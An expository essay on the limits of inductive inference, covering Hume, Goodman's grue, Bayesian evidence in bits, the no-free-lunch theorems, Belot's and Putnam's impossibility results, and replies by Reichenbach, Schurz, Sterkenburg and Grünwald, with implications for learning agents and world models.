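# The Limits of Inductive Inference for Agents That Build Models of the World

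## What inductive inference is and what can run short

Inductive inference means drawing a general rule, or a prediction about unseen cases, from a finite number of observed ones. People do it when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. Scientists do it when they infer a law from a table of measurements. A machine-learning system does it when it uses a finite set of training examples to handle a new input. The bread example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what could justify such an inference, as Henderson recounts in *The Problem of Induction*.

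Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to work out what can be learned by inductive inference and what it requires. The answers matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence because a system that becomes more capable by learning can improve only as fast as its inferences allow. People disagree widely about how little evidence a very capable reasoner would need.

### Deduction and induction

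In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, whereas the premises of an inductive argument give its conclusion only some degree of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives two examples. If every one of 3,200 randomly sampled ravens is black, that strongly supports the claim that all ravens are black. If 62 percent of 400 randomly sampled voters favour a candidate, that supports, with probability at least 0.95, the claim that between 57 and 67 percent of all voters do.

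A valid deduction also stays valid whatever premises are added, whereas a single white raven would refute the conclusion of the first of those inductions. Induction carries this risk because its conclusions go beyond the premises, in this case to ravens nobody has observed.

### Three numbers and too many rules

Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 answer 16, on the rule that each number is double the last. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. This formula arises naturally in geometry, where it gives the largest number of regions into which n circles can divide a plane, according to MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles*.

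Both rules fit the three numbers perfectly, so the numbers give no reason to favour either. A person who answers 16 is relying on something else, perhaps a preference for short descriptions or a memory of school puzzles. The next number would decide between these two rules, since 16 would eliminate the circle formula and 14 would eliminate doubling.

A pattern that holds in the first several cases can still fail in a later one. In *Circle Regions* (2015), a puzzle from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, the solver puts points on the circumference of a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and finds the largest possible number of regions inside. The counts for two to six points are 2, 4, 8, 16, and 31, so the doubling fails at six points.

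| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double each time | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Regions of a plane cut by circles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Regions of a circle cut by lines | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

There are always more such rivals, because for any finite list of numbers, one can write a formula that reproduces the list and then continues with any numbers one chooses.

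A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here. In a 1980 paper quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples, and argued that consistency alone can never determine which generalization to choose. The 2025 review adds that at least one of the rules that fit the data gets every future case wrong, so a learner with a bad enough bias may do worse than one that declines to predict.

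The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules a learner can consider, and restricting it is the crudest form of bias. Suppose a learner's class contains only doubling and the circle formula, but the numbers come from the puzzle with lines. When the learner sees 16, it settles on doubling with complete confidence and is wrong at the next step. If the class instead contains every rule, no amount of data narrows it to one. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, says the designer must find a class large enough to contain a solution but small enough to generalise reliably from a training set of reasonable size.

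Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that one can often escape this dilemma by keeping a very large class and ranking its members. The running example is fitting a polynomial that may include high powers of x, with a penalty that grows with the power. The penalty favours a straight line when the points lie on one, but the fit can still use higher powers when the points follow a more complex curve. On three test problems of varying complexity, a fifteenth-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one, whatever the amount of training data. The ranking is still a soft bias, which enough data can override.

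### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

A *prior* is one way to write a soft bias down: the probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then fixes how the data should change them. For a pair of hypotheses it takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a learner starts at 1,000 to 1 for doubling over the circle formula. Both rules gave the numbers 2, 4 and 8 probability 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the next number is 14, the ratio is zero and doubling is ruled out, however strongly the learner believed in it. Evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises.

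Most evidence is less decisive than a 14. The same entry gives the example of a possibly warped coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. That result is about 18,000 times less probable if the coin is fair than if it has a three-in-four chance of heads. Someone who began 100 to 1 in favour of a fair coin should end up nearly 180 to 1 against it. The starting probability can also matter a great deal. Suppose a medical test detects 99 percent of infections and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of infection to 69 percent if one in ten people in the patient's group has the disease, but to only 2 percent if one in a thousand does.

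Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so it helps to count factors of two. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, an observation twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival is one bit of evidence, one four times as probable is two bits, and the bits from independent observations add up.

One can also picture a bit as halving the number of remaining hypotheses. If a billion equally likely hypotheses split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the answer rules out half of them. Ten such answers leave about a million, twenty about a thousand, and thirty just one, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

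Identifying the right hypothesis takes a little more evidence when the evidence is noisy. Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so a beep is worth two bits. Evidence of strength 131 million to 1, about 27 bits, still lets through one losing ticket on average, so a ticket that passes has only about even odds of being the winner. Getting the chance of error below 1 percent takes about 34 bits. By the same arithmetic, noisy evidence about a billion hypotheses gives roughly even odds at 30 bits and an error below 1 percent at 37.

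These are small numbers. Doubling the list of candidates adds just one bit to the number needed to identify the right one, and 37 bits fit in five bytes of computer memory. An ordinary photograph takes up millions of bytes, so a few pictures might seem enough to identify almost anything.

A bit of evidence and a bit of storage are different quantities. Xu, in *strong evidence is common*, estimates that hearing a stranger give his name provides roughly 24 bits of evidence about what the name is. Yet one second of speech at telephone quality takes 64,000 bits to store. Much of the recording is redundant, and much of the rest reflects the speaker's accent, the echo in the room, or noise. A record of the hundred coin tosses takes 100 bits to store and provides about 14 bits of evidence between the two hypotheses about the coin. An observation that all the surviving hypotheses predicted equally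 well provides no evidence for choosing among them, however large the file, as happened with 2, 4 and 8.

A single lucky observation can carry more bits of evidence than it takes to record. The lottery box's beep, for example, takes one bit to record and carries two bits of evidence. But averaged over the outcomes a learner expects, the evidence cannot exceed the number of bits recorded. An observation that takes a thousand bits to record can reduce the learner's uncertainty about the hypotheses by at most a thousand bits on average, and real observations usually reduce it by far less.

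### Predicting the next observation and knowing the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, in the version before Henderson's, describes a view of induction that it traces to John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap. On this view, the basic inference goes from past cases straight to the next case, and the general rule is a middle step that can be skipped. In the number puzzle, skipping the rule is harmless if the learner is asked only for the fourth number, because doubling and the puzzle with lines both give 16 after 2, 4, 8. A correct answer is therefore no sign that the learner has found the rule. The choice between the rules matters once someone asks for the fifth number. Knowing the rule also does not ensure good predictions. A person who knows that a coin lands heads three times in four will still be wrong on a quarter of the tosses.

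An agent that acts in unfamiliar situations has to predict cases it has not seen, like someone asked for the next numbers in a sequence. This is why researchers want such agents to have *world models*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still used loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and adopts a broad definition that includes almost any useful learned representation of an environment. A stricter definition is more helpful for examining the limits of inference. In this stricter sense, a world model is an internal description of how an environment's states change and respond to actions, which the agent can use to make predictions it was not trained on.

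Two parts of that definition make the task hard. First, states are often hidden, so the agent has to infer them from partial observations. For example, a camera can show a cup but not how full it is. Second, the description must cover responses to actions. Zhu distinguishes two kinds of model. One predicts the next observation from earlier observations alone and can learn from ordinary video. The other also takes into account what the agent does, so it needs a record of actions and their results.

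The usual guarantees in statistics assume that examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they come independently of one another from a single unchanging distribution. Such agents tend to violate this assumption. The distribution can change over time. The voter poll from February 2004 supports a claim about voters at around that time, but opinion could move before the November election, and a margin of error calculated in February doesn't allow for that. Examples can also depend on one another. A learner gets little more information from a thousand consecutive video frames of an empty room than from one frame. The simplest guarantee that Wilson presents for performance on unseen data assumes independence, and researchers had to adapt guarantees of this kind for language models because words in a text depend on the words before them.

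An agent's actions upset both halves, because they help determine what it sees next. Zhu describes this problem in a robot that learns by copying human demonstrations. The robot's small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrators rarely showed, where it makes more errors, and these compound.

### What can run short

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every hypothesis and update the probability of each exactly. Any real learner, human or machine, is a *bounded agent*, with finite data, memory and computing time. It can run short of four things.

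A learner can run short of assumptions. Without a bias toward some rules over others, it can never single out a rule from the data, and a mistaken bias can lead it to the wrong one. It can also run short of observations. The number it needs to reach a stated accuracy and confidence is called the sample complexity.

A learner can also run short of computation, and its need for computation grows quite differently from its need for evidence. Zack_M_Davis notes in *Amount of Evidence* that the exact Bayesian calculation is usually intractable in practice. For example, picking one hypothesis out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 bits of evidence, which might arrive in a moment, but checking the candidates one by one at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. Each doubling of the number of hypotheses requires only one more bit of evidence but doubles the work of a brute-force search.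 A learner may therefore have enough data to determine the answer and still be unable to find it, unless it has a more efficient method than checking each hypothesis in turn.

The last thing that can run short is the chance to intervene, which means setting part of the world to a chosen value and seeing what follows. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but someone who only watches barometers may not discover that pushing the needle down doesn't change the weather. Zhu points out that experiments in the physical world are also slow and expensive. They may break things, and often nobody can restore the starting conditions for a second try.

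Theorems, experiments on trained models and measurements of learning curves each provide evidence about one or more of these four shortages, but seldom all four. A proof that a certain number of examples is enough may assume a learner with unlimited computing time. A trained model that fails to find a law may have lacked data, a suitable bias or any opportunity to experiment, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which.

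Limits also differ in whether they prevent a learner from ever inferring something or only slow it down. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything a learner could observe, no amount of data will distinguish them, though an intervention might if it makes new kinds of observation possible. Nor can any data raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

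Other limits only affect how many observations an inference needs and how long they take to collect. It is possible to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, but collecting the 14 bits that a hundred tosses gave in the earlier example takes about 50,000 tosses. The time this takes depends on how quickly observations come in. A thousand people, each tossing an identical coin, would finish in a few minutes. A medical trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, regardless of how many patients join or how clever the person analyzing the results is.

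## Arguments that no evidence supports a prediction without assumptions

A learner can often collect more observations, but Hume argued that no number of them can replace assumptions. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems that many readers took to be a mathematical version of Hume's argument.

### Hume's dilemma

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what reasoning leads people from the fact that past loaves of bread nourished them to the conclusion that the next one will.

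Reasoning without experience can't support a prediction. Hume imagines Adam on his first day, with perfect rational faculties, looking at water. Adam couldn't infer from its fluidity or transparency that it could suffocate him. He has to learn this from experience, but his experience covers only particular objects at particular times, which don't include the next lake he comes to. To draw a conclusion about that lake, he needs the further premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that nature "continues always uniformly the same". Hume had already stated this premise in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* (1739).

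Hume considers two ways to establish that premise. The first is demonstration, as in geometry, which works only for statements whose denial is a contradiction. But nature could change its course without contradiction. For example, we can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. The second way is to argue from experience that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, but this assumes the premise in question. Hume thinks there are no other kinds of argument, so he concludes that no argument supports it.

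The same objection applies to the weaker claim that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Past frequencies could, without contradiction, be a poor guide to future ones, and arguing that they will be a good guide because they have been so far is circular in the same way.

Bayes' rule is pure mathematics, but using it to make predictions requires assumptions that may depend on experience. Henderson works through an example in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, putting it back each time. If every proportion of white balls is equally probable at the start, then after 100 white draws in a row the probability that the next ball is white is 101/102, or about 0.99. This calculation assumes that the draws are independent, that the proportion stays fixed, and that the prior is the right one. According to Henderson, philosophers have largely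 given up looking for an argument that would determine the prior without any appeal to experience.

Hume noted that people draw conclusions from a hundred uniform trials that they would not draw from one, but he could not imagine any reasoning that would do the same. Bayes' rule provides such reasoning once a prior is given, because the extra trials count against rival hypotheses that fit the first one. But the prior must list those rivals and assign their probabilities before the first trial.

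Hume still expected bread to nourish him. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote. He attributed the expectation to habit, since infants and animals also learn from experience without any argument. Scholars disagree about whether he meant that inductions are unjustified or only that reason doesn't produce them. On either reading, an infant and Adam with his perfect faculties face the same problem, so greater intelligence doesn't remove it. The argument also doesn't limit how much either could learn once they assume that the future will resemble the past.

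### Grue and other rivals

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even a proof that the future will resemble the past would not be enough to support a prediction. The future always resembles the past in some respects and differs in others, so a learner also has to know which respects matter.

Goodman's example uses an invented word, *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone observes it before, say, 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colors for an emerald first observed in 2051.

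Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. This was his answer to most people's objection to "grue", that its definition contains a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Let *bleen* mean blue if someone observes the thing before 2050, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", as grue for things observed before 2050 and bleen for the rest. Goodman concluded, as the philosopher Reza Negarestani recounts in an essay for Glass Bead, that no rule about the logical form of a hypothesis can separate the patterns worth extending from the others. "Green" has the advantage because people have used it in a great many predictions. Goodman called this entrenchment, and a different community could have entrenched "grue".

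The symmetry between the two words is hard to maintain outside a toy example. A simple light sensor can sort green emeralds from blue ones, but sorting grue from bleen also requires a record of when somebody first observed each stone. A speaker of the grue language could redescribe the sensor, its optics and the chemistry of the stone too, but would have to rewrite most of physics to match. Ordinary physics therefore gives a reason to prefer "green", but people arrived at that physics by induction, and a learner starting from nothing doesn't have it.

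Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, treat this as a problem of describing induction, separate from Hume's problem of justifying it. Someone with a guarantee that induction works would still not know how to do it. A designer of learning machines therefore has to supply a vocabulary or some ordering of the hypotheses before "continue the pattern" can serve as an instruction. Learning theorists have since compared such orderings by how often they require a learner to switch hypotheses.

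Waiting until 2051 would settle the choice between green and this version of grue. Philosophers use the word *underdetermination* for the wider problem that the same evidence can fit several theories. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a theory yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. By the 1840s, for example, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the law, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, proposed another unseen planet. That planet didn't exist, and Newton's law was wrong. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

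More observation eventually settled both cases. But it could not settle whether the solar system is at rest in Newton's absolute space or moving through it at a constant speed, because Newton's theory predicts the same observations either way. Philosophers disagree about whether every theory has a rival that predicts the same observations or only a few do. Such rivals matter only to someone who wants to know what the world is like, since ignoring them doesn't make predictions any worse.

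### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Schaffer asked how well a learner predicts across every possible world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with three mornings of oatmeal. Each morning the oatmeal is either tasty (T) or not (N), and a learner predicts which before eating, knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm specifies a prediction for every possible past: one for the first morning, two for the second, and four for the third. Each of these seven predictions can be T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

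Here is how many predictions three of those algorithms get wrong in each history. The last two both guess T on the first morning.

| History | Always predict T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, as would the columns for the other 125 algorithms. Each morning, one outcome makes an algorithm's prediction right and the other makes it wrong, so each possible sequence of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. Every algorithm therefore has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three, and 1 in one. If the eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2, the same as a coin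 toss.

The original theorems are about classification. Suppose a bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and that these features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner that has seen six kinds knows their labels, which leaves four possibilities for the other two. Whatever pair of labels it predicts, both are right in one of the four possibilities, only one is right in two of them, and neither is right in the last. Its average error is again 1/2.

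In general, a learner's expected error on cases outside its training sample is 1/2 when averaged over every possible labelling of the cases, with equal weight on each. This holds for any learner, any finite set of cases with two possible labels, and any training sample that doesn't cover all the cases. The theorem also holds when the labels are partly random, and when some cases turn up more often than others. It assumes that every mistake counts equally, and may fail for other ways of scoring predictions.

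The phrase "outside its training sample" is essential. If the test included the six bowls the learner had already seen, a learner that memorised them would have an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds, and one that reversed the labels it had seen would have an average error of 7/8. Wolpert preferred to exclude seen cases because he held that generalising means handling new ones, but most learning theory includes them.

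Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the choice between the two measures of error usually doesn't explain the clash between the theorems and the successes of learning theory. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible cases. If all are equally likely, a learner that has seen fewer than a million of them will almost never meet the same one twice, and the two measures differ on average by less than about one in a million.

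### Whether all learners are equal

Wolpert summarized his view as being that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. Cross-validation, a standard method, holds back part of the data and keeps whichever candidate does best on that part. In Wolpert's view, it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever does worst.

That conclusion relies on giving every labelling, or every history, the same probability, which amounts to assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin decides each outcome. Someone who assumes this and has eaten a thousand tasty bowls in a row must still give the next bowl a probability of exactly 1/2 of being tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". All learners do equally badly in such a universe because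 past outcomes carry no information about future ones.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely is itself an assumption, because the result depends on which possibilities are treated alike. In the urn example, the calculation that gave 0.99 after 100 white draws assigned equal probability to every *proportion* of white balls. Wolpert's average instead assigns equal probability to every *sequence* of outcomes, and under that prior the probability that the next ball is white is still 0.5 after 100 white draws. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that this second prior makes strong assumptions. Anyone who holds it is certain, before seeing any draws, that the two outcomes will be equally common in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

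Wolpert knew that the average described a random universe and never claimed that algorithms do equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who prefers a different distribution has to justify it, and that algorithms again do equally well when averaged over all the distributions one might choose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average depends on weighting those distributions equally, so the same objection applies to it. They also see no reason to accept that the universe draws its learning problems from a distribution. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the equality claim, including when people cite the theorems in disputes about how fast an AI system could improve itself.

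The uniform average blocks one reply to Hume. The philosopher Roger White suggested in 2015 that induction might fail only under a very specific arrangement of things, so someone who spread their confidence evenly over all possibilities should expect it to work. Henderson notes that the theorems challenge this argument. If confidence is spread evenly over all possible sequences, every method has an expected error of 1/2.

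A weaker result holds without any distribution over worlds. For every learner whose conclusions depend on the data alone, there is a world in which it does badly and some other learner does well. In a version from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, a learner that sees no more than half of the possible cases will, in some world, have an expected error of at least a quarter, even though another learner makes no mistakes there. So every such learner has an inductive bias, which makes it do badly in some worlds that another learner could learn perfectly.

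Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, strengthened this result, also without assigning probabilities to worlds. His learners see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predict each digit before it appears. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Belot proved that every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. A successful learner predicts every digit correctly after its last mistake, so its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite beginning therefore has only one continuation that the learner predicts without error, and there are only countably many finite beginnings.

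A more lenient standard allows the learner to keep making mistakes as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero. The sequences on which it succeeds and those on which it fails are then both uncountable, but the successes form a meagre set. This can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding one or more digits to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. Here the second player can do so by contradicting the learner's predictions on each turn until at least half of all its predictions so far are wrong.

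Belot also proved that no learner is best. Under some standards of success, every learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where that learner fails. Under others, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some learners are strictly better than others, contrary to Wolpert's slogan.

These results avoid the objection to Wolpert's average, but here "failures are more common" compares the sizes of sets of logical possibilities. It doesn't give the probability that a learner will meet one of the failures. In the same sense, a typical continuous curve is too jagged to have a slope anywhere, yet engineers routinely work with smooth curves. When Belot requires both the learner and the sequence to follow a computable rule, successes and failures are equally numerous in the ordinary sense, and he needs a more specialised notion of size to show that successes are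 rare.

### Replies that aim at Hume's question

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, tried to justify induction without showing that it will work. His rule is to estimate the long-run frequency of an event by the frequency observed so far. If there is a long-run frequency, the estimate will eventually get as close to it as we like and stay that close, because that is what "long-run frequency" means. If there isn't one, no method could have found it. A person who wants to know the frequency therefore loses nothing by using the rule. *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (Shaffer, 2017) restates the argument in terms of decision theory, in part using the minimax principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

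Reichenbach's argument isn't circular, but it proves very little. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* objects that "eventually" may come far too late to be useful. A great many other rules also have the same guarantee. For example, a rule that answers "one half" for the first billion observations and only then switches to the observed frequency would also find the long-run frequency if there is one. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledges that most other philosophers remained unpersuaded. The argument gives someone with plenty of time a reason to try induction, but Hume wanted a reason to trust it about the next loaf.

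A related idea is that induction would notice any other method that worked and take it over. Schurz developed this into a theory of *meta-induction*, which PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists among the recent systematic responses to Hume. The meta-inductive learner watches a group of other predictors, which may include scientists, astrologers and coin-tossers, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those with better records. A theorem from the mathematics of sequential prediction shows how well this can work. With *m* predictors and *n* rounds, a suitable weighting keeps the learner's average loss within

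√(ln *m* / 2*n*)

of the best predictor's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten predictors and a thousand rounds, the gap is at most about 0.034. The theorem does require a scoring rule under which averaging predictions never costs more than the average of their scores. It needs no assumption that the future resembles the past, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the events.

Schurz then observes that ordinary inductive methods have had the best record so far, so a meta-inductive learner should favour them now. The argument isn't circular, because the case for following the best record comes from mathematics.

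This reply comes closest to answering the sceptic, because it gives a reason, independent of experience, to choose among methods in a particular way. But it doesn't show that the chosen method will do well. If every available predictor does badly, the meta-inductive learner will too. The guarantee also covers only the total record after *n* rounds, so a method that has led for a thousand rounds can still fail on the next one. The theorem is consistent with Wolpert's average because no predictor has a lasting advantage in a universe of coin tosses, so matching the best one gives no lasting advantage either.

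### Replies that change the question

Other philosophers deny that induction needs a single general premise about nature. Elliott Sober argues that Hume made a logical error. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. John Norton's *material theory of induction* similarly holds that particular facts, rather than general rules, license inductions. In one of his examples, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C are good evidence that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element generally share a melting point. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax is weak, even if they all melt at the same temperature, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

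This describes how scientists reason better than any appeal to the uniformity of nature does. But it has an obvious gap as an answer to Hume. Chemists learned about melting points by earlier inductions, which needed facts of their own, so the circle is replaced by a regress. Samir Okasha, another defender of the local view, finds the regress less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, though they agree that the assumptions people actually argue about are local.

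They apply the same idea to machine learning. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a function that takes in data and outputs a conclusion. Many standard methods also take in a *model*, which here means the hypothesis class or prior that the user chooses. One can ask whether such a method makes good use of the model it is given, but it makes little sense to ask whether the method is justified without one.

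Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in the hypothesis class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the examples are i.i.d., its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most the same square-root expression as before, with the number of rules in place of the number of predictors. For a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is at most 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, comes within the same margin of the worst rule in the class. So if the class contains a useful rule, empirical risk minimisation is provably better than its opposite.

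The proof also holds in Wolpert's random universe. In that universe, with enough examples, the best and worst rules in the class would both be wrong about half the time, so picking the best one would gain nothing.

This explains why a data scientist can reasonably prefer cross-validation to its opposite, and it refutes the claim that learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems contradict each other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that someone still has to justify the model and the assumption that the examples are i.i.d., which soon raises Hume's problem of induction again. They also admit that deep learning fits their scheme badly. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so choosing the network expresses very little bias. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

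Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that a preference for simple solutions suits many different problems because real data are highly compressible. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer. Short programs are scarce, so compressible data are rare among all possible data. For strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's uniform average therefore puts nearly all its weight on data that have no pattern to find and so do not resemble real datasets.

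Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks have this same bias toward low complexity. Networks designed for images could compress datasets from apparently unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. If real problems and learners both tend toward low complexity, one general-purpose learner can handle many fields, and the no-free-lunch theorems are no reason to expect each field to need its own.

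That is a serious argument about engineering, although researchers may collect datasets where they already expect a pattern, which would make the world look more regular than it is. The argument doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because the compressible datasets are all from the past, and expecting the next one to be compressible is another induction.

### Hume's argument against inductive machines

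Negarestani's essay in Glass Bead uses these arguments against the view in artificial intelligence that general intelligence is nothing more than very good inductive prediction. His targets are theories that equate intelligence with compressing data. Suppose a machine uses some formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Negarestani argues that the formula can't both be a truth of logic and carry information about the future. He adds that the machine's records of the past are as open to doubt as its predictions. Bertrand Russell observed that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with memories of a past that never happened, and nothing in the present would contradict this.

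Goodman's riddle shows that no purely formal rule can choose which patterns to extend, and Hilary Putnam proved that no computable machine can learn every computable pattern. Defenders of the view usually respond that the machine should prefer simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter programs. Negarestani finds this circular because the proof that such a preference leads to the truth assumes that a computable process generates the data. In his reconstruction, the proof shows only that predictors built on this assumption are reliable when it is true.

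Negarestani is right that the guarantee is conditional, but so are the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation, and a conditional guarantee can still be informative. His remedy is a mind that combines induction with deduction, abduction (reasoning to the best explanation) and an understanding of meaning. This may be good advice for designing a machine, but it doesn't answer Hume any better than induction alone does. Deduction adds nothing to what the premises already contain. Abduction needs a further principle because, as Henderson points out, a law that holds only in the region observed so far would also explain the observations, and something has to rank it as the worse explanation. If Hume's argument shows that an inductive machine isn't rational, it shows the same about people, who still learn a good deal.

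## Theorems about learners meant to handle every computable pattern

Nearly all the sequences that defeat a learner in Belot's theorems are ones that no computer program could generate. If nature never produces such sequences, a designer can ignore them and settle for a learner that eventually masters every sequence a program could generate. Such a learner would still handle number puzzles, the digits of π and any law of physics that a computer can simulate.

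### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam examined this aim in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. First, it should learn every computable pattern, meaning that if the data follow a computable rule, the probability it gives to the rule's next prediction should eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) goes through the proof that no formula meets both conditions.

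The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s that it fails to predict. At each step, the next digit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. The sequence is still computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying this rule.

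The urn calculation from the previous section is a good victim. It began with every proportion of white balls equally probable, and after *n* draws with *k* whites it gives the next white a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 1 for white, the construction starts like this:

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
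| 1 0 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The result is the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The urn formula never detects this pattern because it ignores the order of the draws.

An obvious repair is to keep separate counts of what follows a 1 and what follows a 0. The repaired formula soon learns the alternating sequence. But applying the same recipe to it produces 1, 1, 0 and then 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever, which it never learns. Someone could repair this fault too, but the recipe would then produce another sequence that the newest formula never learns.

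The defeating sequence is about as simple as the predictor, because its program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this to show that a computable predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must have a program of roughly *n* bits or more. So no short algorithm can learn all moderately complex sequences, even with unlimited data and computing time. A simple predictor can still learn *some* very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complex the beginning.

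A learner cannot escape these limits by running every program, discarding those that contradict the data, and predicting with the first survivor. Some programs stop printing digits and never resume, and no general method can tell a stalled program from a slow one. Legg shows that the problem can be solved for programs of up to *n* bits if the designer knows how many of them print forever. The learner can then run them all in parallel, wait until that many have printed enough digits, and ignore the rest. Writing this number down takes about *n* bits, in line with Legg's minimum, and no algorithm can compute it for every *n*.

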